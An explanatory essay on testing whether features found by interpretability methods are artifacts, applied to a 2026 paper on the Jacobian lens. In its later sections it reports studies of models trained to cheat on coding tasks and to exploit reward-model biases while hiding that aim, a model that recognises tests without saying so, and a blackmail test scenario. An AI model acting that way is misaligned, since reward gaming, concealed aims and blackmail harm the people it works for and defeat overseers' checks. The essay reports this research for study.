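Méloux and colleagues ran a patching test on their XOR network, and two incompatible algorithms passed it. A perfect score therefore does not show that a feature belongs to a network. Researchers also have to test for the specific ways their method could have produced the feature. Six tests that would have helped researchers assess the mesosome also work on networks.

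The "blue square" entry is a good test case because we know the right answer. The network represents only colours and shapes, as perpendicular directions of length 1, so the entry is an artifact if a researcher interprets it as a separate representation.

### Vary the suspected cause

The *Methanobacterium* researchers used this test when they changed the buffer and the internal membranes disappeared. For a sparse autoencoder, the researcher changes either the sparsity penalty, the dictionary size, the training text or the seed, keeps the rest fixed, and checks whether the feature changes too. "Blue square" does badly on this test because it appears in a nine-entry dictionary but not in a six-entry one, although the network is the same.

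A real feature can also come and go with the settings. Suppose a feature has strength s along an entry's direction, which has length 1. The best value z for that entry minimises

(s − z)² + λz

which gives z = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, an autoencoder records a feature of strength 0.3 as 0.1. With λ = 0.8, it records nothing. A small dictionary can likewise miss a rare feature for lack of room. A feature that disappears may therefore only have become too faint for the method. It is more suspicious if an entry's meaning changes steadily with a setting, just as it was suspicious that mesosomes moved inwards during fixation.

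If the feature stays the same, the settings did not produce it, at least over the range the researcher tried. It could still come from something all the runs shared. For example, trying five penalty sizes does not show what would happen without a penalty.

### Run the method on a randomised network

Platelets from patients with Hermansky–Pudlak syndrome have almost no dense bodies, so they served as this kind of control. For a network, the researcher replaces the trained weights with random numbers of similar size and repeats the whole analysis, including choosing the best examples and naming the features. One random network is not enough, because scores vary. If training makes no difference, the trained network has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than 19 random ones.

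A pass means that the text, the network's architecture and the analysis do not produce the result without training. But some artifacts appear only when the method is applied to a trained network. Similarly, mesosomes form when a fixative folds a bacterium's membrane, so a block of resin without bacteria would contain none. A random network might have no "blue square" entry because it lacks clear directions for blue and square that the penalty could merge.

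If a feature fails the test, the researcher cannot credit it to training, as with the entry for "Tuesday", but the trained network may still have the feature.

### Plant a structure and look for it

Hacking's lettered grid let microscopists check an instrument against an object whose structure they knew. Interpretability researchers can run a similar check by building activations from known features, or training a network to have a known property, and then counting what the method finds, what it misses and what it reports that isn't there.

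Korznikov and colleagues compared each feature they had planted with the most similar entry in the autoencoder's dictionary. In 100 dimensions, a dictionary of 3,200 random directions will typically contain one with a cosine similarity of about 0.34 to any given feature, so only a much closer match is informative.

Their planted features pointed in random directions, whereas real concepts come in related groups. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic benchmark in which features are correlated, form hierarchies and overlap because there are more of them than dimensions. It reproduces several problems known from language models, such as dictionaries that reconstruct activations well but have poor features. It also revealed a new problem with the matching pursuit autoencoder, which picks dictionary entries one at a time, each time choosing the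 one that best fits what remains of the activation. The autoencoder exploited the noise from overlapping directions, which improved its reconstruction without helping it learn the planted features.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial data to test the benchmarks. The researchers trained 35 autoencoders, five kinds at seven levels of sparsity, each with 4,096 entries for data containing 16,384 features. They added autoencoders with random weights, an autoencoder with shuffled decoder directions, and a "perfect oracle" that has the exact directions and activity of 4,096 planted features. A reliable benchmark should score the oracle well above the random and shuffled autoencoders.

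The shuffled autoencoder is a particularly useful control because its entries are active at the same times as before but have the wrong directions. A benchmark that measures only when entries are active cannot detect this damage. The oracle could expose a different fault because it contains only a quarter of the features. An autoencoder that blends some of the others into its entries might reconstruct the data better than the oracle while describing each feature less accurately.

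A method that succeeds on planted data can find features of the planted kind, but its success doesn't show that a real network contains them. Korznikov and colleagues built their activations to fit the superposition hypothesis, under which a network's activations are sparse sums of feature directions. A method could do well on all such data and still give misleading results on a network whose activations are structured differently.

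### Use a method that does not share the cause

For the mesosome, the second method was freeze-fracture of unfixed cells. The researcher has to name the suspected cause first, because two methods can differ in many ways and still share it. The three most common methods in interpretability overlap considerably:

| | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder | Patching along a searched direction |
|---|---|---|---|
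| Researcher chooses the concept beforehand | yes | no | yes |
| Rewards sparsity | usually not | yes | no |
| Uses the network's output | no | usually not | yes |
| Depends on the choice of text | yes | yes | yes |
| Describes a feature as a direction | yes | yes | yes |

A linear probe would confirm "blue square" even if the autoencoder's sparsity penalty had produced that feature, although the probe itself usually has no such penalty. With weights w = blue + square, the probe scores 2 for a blue square, 1 for a blue circle or a red square, and 0 for a red circle, so a cut-off of 1.5 picks out the blue squares perfectly. The probe and the autoencoder agree because both represent a feature as a direction, and the sum of two directions is also a direction.

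When two methods give the same result, it is less likely to be caused by something peculiar to one of them. Here, agreement would show that the direction can be found without an autoencoder, but not that the network treats blue squares as a unit.

### Intervene, with controls

Hacking's advice to interfere is easy to apply to a network. The researcher removes the activity along a feature's direction, adds to it or swaps it for another, and checks whether the output changes as expected. Random directions serve as a control, but the random change should be as large as the real one. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/2,304 of an activation's squared length, or about 0.04%. Removing a direction that carries 5% makes a change more than a hundred times larger by that measure, so a bigger effect would prove little. Directions for other real features are a stricter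 control, since a network may respond more to any meaningful direction than to a random one.

This test is weak on its own, because an artifact made from real material will also respond predictably to interventions that change that material. Mesosomes, for example, grew when a drug blocked protein synthesis in the cell, probably because the fixative then had more spare membrane to fold.

Higgins and Daneo-Moore could change only the cell and then measure the mesosome. Interpretability researchers can change the feature itself and observe the output, which is better evidence, but the entry "blue square" would also pass that test. A blue square's activation lies entirely along the entry's direction, so removing that direction erases both colour and shape, and the network can no longer answer questions about either. A random change of the same size would usually impair the network's answers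 less.

Trying the same removal on a blue circle is more revealing. The activation changes from

blue + circle

to

½ blue + circle − ½ square

If the network had a separate, perpendicular representation of blue squares, it would have been inactive for the blue circle, and removing it would have changed nothing. Removing the entry damaged the blue circle, which shows that the entry overlaps with the direction for blue. Researchers should therefore also intervene on inputs where the feature is supposed to be absent.

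With good controls, a successful intervention shows that the direction can affect the output in a specific way, but not that the network normally uses it. The patch that switched on an idle unit is an example.

### Explain how the artifact would arise

Timing the glutaraldehyde reaction helped test whether the mesosome was an artifact because, if the fixative folds membranes, the folds should develop as it acts. Researchers can test a network's feature similarly by stating how the method could create it, working out what else would follow if it did, and finding conditions in which the feature should then disappear.

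Suppose a researcher suspects that the penalty has merged two directions that the network keeps separate. The network then does nothing special for blue squares, and its recorded activations should satisfy

blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle

because the right-hand side is (blue + circle) + (red + square) − (red + circle), which leaves blue + square. This check requires no autoencoder or probe. If the two sides differ by more than the ordinary variation between examples, the network has something extra for the combination, and merging by the penalty is not the whole explanation.

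*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues mathematically that sparse autoencoders usually fail to recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse, with very few active at once. On synthetic data, each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary represented fewer true features as those features were made sparser, as the theory predicts. The prediction is difficult to check in a real network because nobody can adjust the sparsity of its features in this way.

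If a feature remains where it should vanish if a proposed explanation were correct, it did not arise in that way, but it could have arisen in another. Similarly, Higgins and Daneo-Moore's growth measurements ruled out mesosomes made of new membrane, but not mesosomes formed by folding existing membrane.

### Where microscopy is a poor guide

Unlike microscopists, interpretability researchers can read activations exactly and run a network twice on the same input with a single number changed. Bacteriologists could not both fix and freeze the same cell, so they had to compare groups of cells that might have differed in other ways.

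The right answer is harder to define for a network than for a cell. A mesosome either was or was not in the living cell, and frozen sections eventually gave microscopists a view they could trust. No interpretability method is trusted in the same way. Several decompositions may also describe the same activations equally well, as with the unstable directions that Gerasimov and colleagues found within reproducible regions. Tests for artifacts will not help researchers choose among descriptions that are all accurate.

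One option is to choose the best explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes a framework of explanatory virtues for interpretability. Philosophers often count simplicity as such a virtue, but it needs care here because a sparsity penalty already favors simple descriptions, and that preference produced the "blue square" entry.

Others doubt that features are the right unit. Leask and colleagues' dictionaries gave no unique list of indivisible features, and the reproducible regions suggest that a group of directions is sometimes a better unit than a single one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should examine the field's concepts and assumptions as well as its models, and that philosophers can help. The concept of a "feature" needs this attention because researchers use the word for a dictionary entry,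 for a direction that a network uses and for the property that the direction tracks, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

Researchers can also intervene more freely in a network than in a bacterium. Drugs and cold can put a bacterium in an abnormal state, but a researcher can set an activation to any number, including one that no text would produce. The response then shows what the network can be made to do, which may not be what it does on real text. Researchers can recognise such cases if they first record the normal range of activations and which values occur together.

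### The Jacobian lens

We can apply these tests to a claim published in July 2026 by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model has a small set of representations that it can report, call up on instruction and use in reasoning, alongside much more processing that it cannot report. They compare this set to the global workspace in a neuroscience theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

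They found these representations with a new method, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the activation h would change the activation in the final layer, now or later in the text, and averages the result over a thousand passages:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Combining J with the table that turns final activations into words gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. On average, activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to output "spider" at some point.

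When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" along the two directions, the model answered 6. Similar swaps produced the expected new answer for 70% of 50 questions.

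### Which tests the claim has faced

Gurnee and colleagues varied the lens by changing which layer counts as final, which later tokens count, how they average and how many passages they use. The results were broadly similar, and ten passages were enough to beat two older methods of the same kind. They also confirmed key results on two other Claude models. But every version defines a representation by its effect on what the model will output, so agreement among them cannot show whether the model has a workspace that is not organised around words. Gurnee and colleagues leave that possibility open.

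The paper reports no test on a network with random weights. This matters little for the spider experiment, since a random network could not answer the question, but it matters more for claims about the model's structure, such as the finding that the next layer amplifies word directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Random directions are a good control for whether word directions are special within the trained model, but they cannot show how much of the difference comes from training and how much from the architecture and the way the lens selects directions.

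To test the lens on planted structure, the team used two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The other had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers and to hide this aim. The lens showed "reward" or "bias" in the second model even on unrelated questions, such as what 17 times 23 is. It showed neither word in a comparison model without the hidden aim.

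This is good evidence that the lens can reveal a planted aim. However, the researchers already knew the aim, and a blind test would show whether someone who did not know it could find it. The other teams had also planted a behaviour, without controlling how the model would represent it. Testing the workspace claim directly would require networks built with and without a workspace.

Several other methods support parts of the claim. One, a natural-language autoencoder, turns an activation into a text description and then tries to rebuild the activation from the text. In transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6, it had flagged points where the model seemed to recognise a test without saying so. A score based on the lens ranked a flagged point above an unflagged one about 85% of the time. This agreement is only moderately independent evidence, because both methods read the same activations and describe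 them in words, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that natural-language autoencoders can invent content.

In another experiment, which did not use the lens, the team gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences containing a blend of two countries' names and measured how close the resulting activation was to each country's own activation. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it was usually close to one country's activation or the other's. Measurements with the lens had put the start of the workspace at the same depth. This supports the view that something changes there, but not the view that the lens captures everything the model could report.

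The most impressive evidence comes from the interventions. The team built representations of concepts without using the lens, then split each into a component that a few word directions could describe and a remainder. They swapped each part separately in two kinds of task. In one, the model named an item it had been told to think of, and a swap succeeded if the new item was among its five most likely outputs. In the other, the model had to infer an unstated intermediate concept, and a swap succeeded if the new answer was its most likely output.

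| What they swapped | Success in naming | Success in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| Component that word directions describe | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the word component held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The component accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the variance in the naming task and 10% to 15% in the reasoning task. The naming result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words. The reasoning result is more informative, since the swapped concept was not the answer.

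In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the team swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then called the language French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. A swap that merely disrupted the model or pushed it towards French words would probably have affected the continuation too.

Some interventions need more controls. In a test scenario where the model could blackmail an executive, the team removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Attempted blackmail rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13. The team compared this only with runs where they removed nothing, so removing the same number of unrelated word directions might have a similar effect. In another experiment, doubling the strength of a swap raised its success from 76 of 192 trials to 101, but a double-strength swap is also more likely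 to create an activation that the model would never produce itself.

Gurnee and colleagues also considered how their results might be artifacts. The "spider" direction might already contain some "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. If so, swapping spider for ant should work at the same depth as swapping 8 for 6. They found that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which makes this explanation unlikely.

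The researchers could not settle why the lens shows almost nothing meaningful in the first third of the network. Those layers may contain nothing the model could report, or the lens may be unable to read them. The lens might fail because it averages over contexts. If activity along some early direction makes "orange" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero and the lens shows nothing. If this explanation is right, the word should reappear when researchers average over one kind of context at a time.

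The lens may also have affected the estimate of how much the workspace holds. Gurnee and colleagues found about 25 word directions active at once. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache suggested in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the lens had inflated this number, because several words can describe one object or scene. Additional experiments support this. After reading only "shark", the model also had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" active. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were active at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

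In the same commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads a rival interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. These replications help rule out coding errors and peculiarities of Claude. But to the extent that they use the same lens, they share its possible artifacts, much as laboratories that used the same fixative all produced the same artifact, the mesosome.

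Even an accurate list of active words may not be the right description. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model connects them. They also note that many combinations of word directions can add up to the same activation, so the list depends partly on the procedure that chooses among them. If the model reasons with relations between concepts, the lens could identify every concept correctly and still miss those relations.
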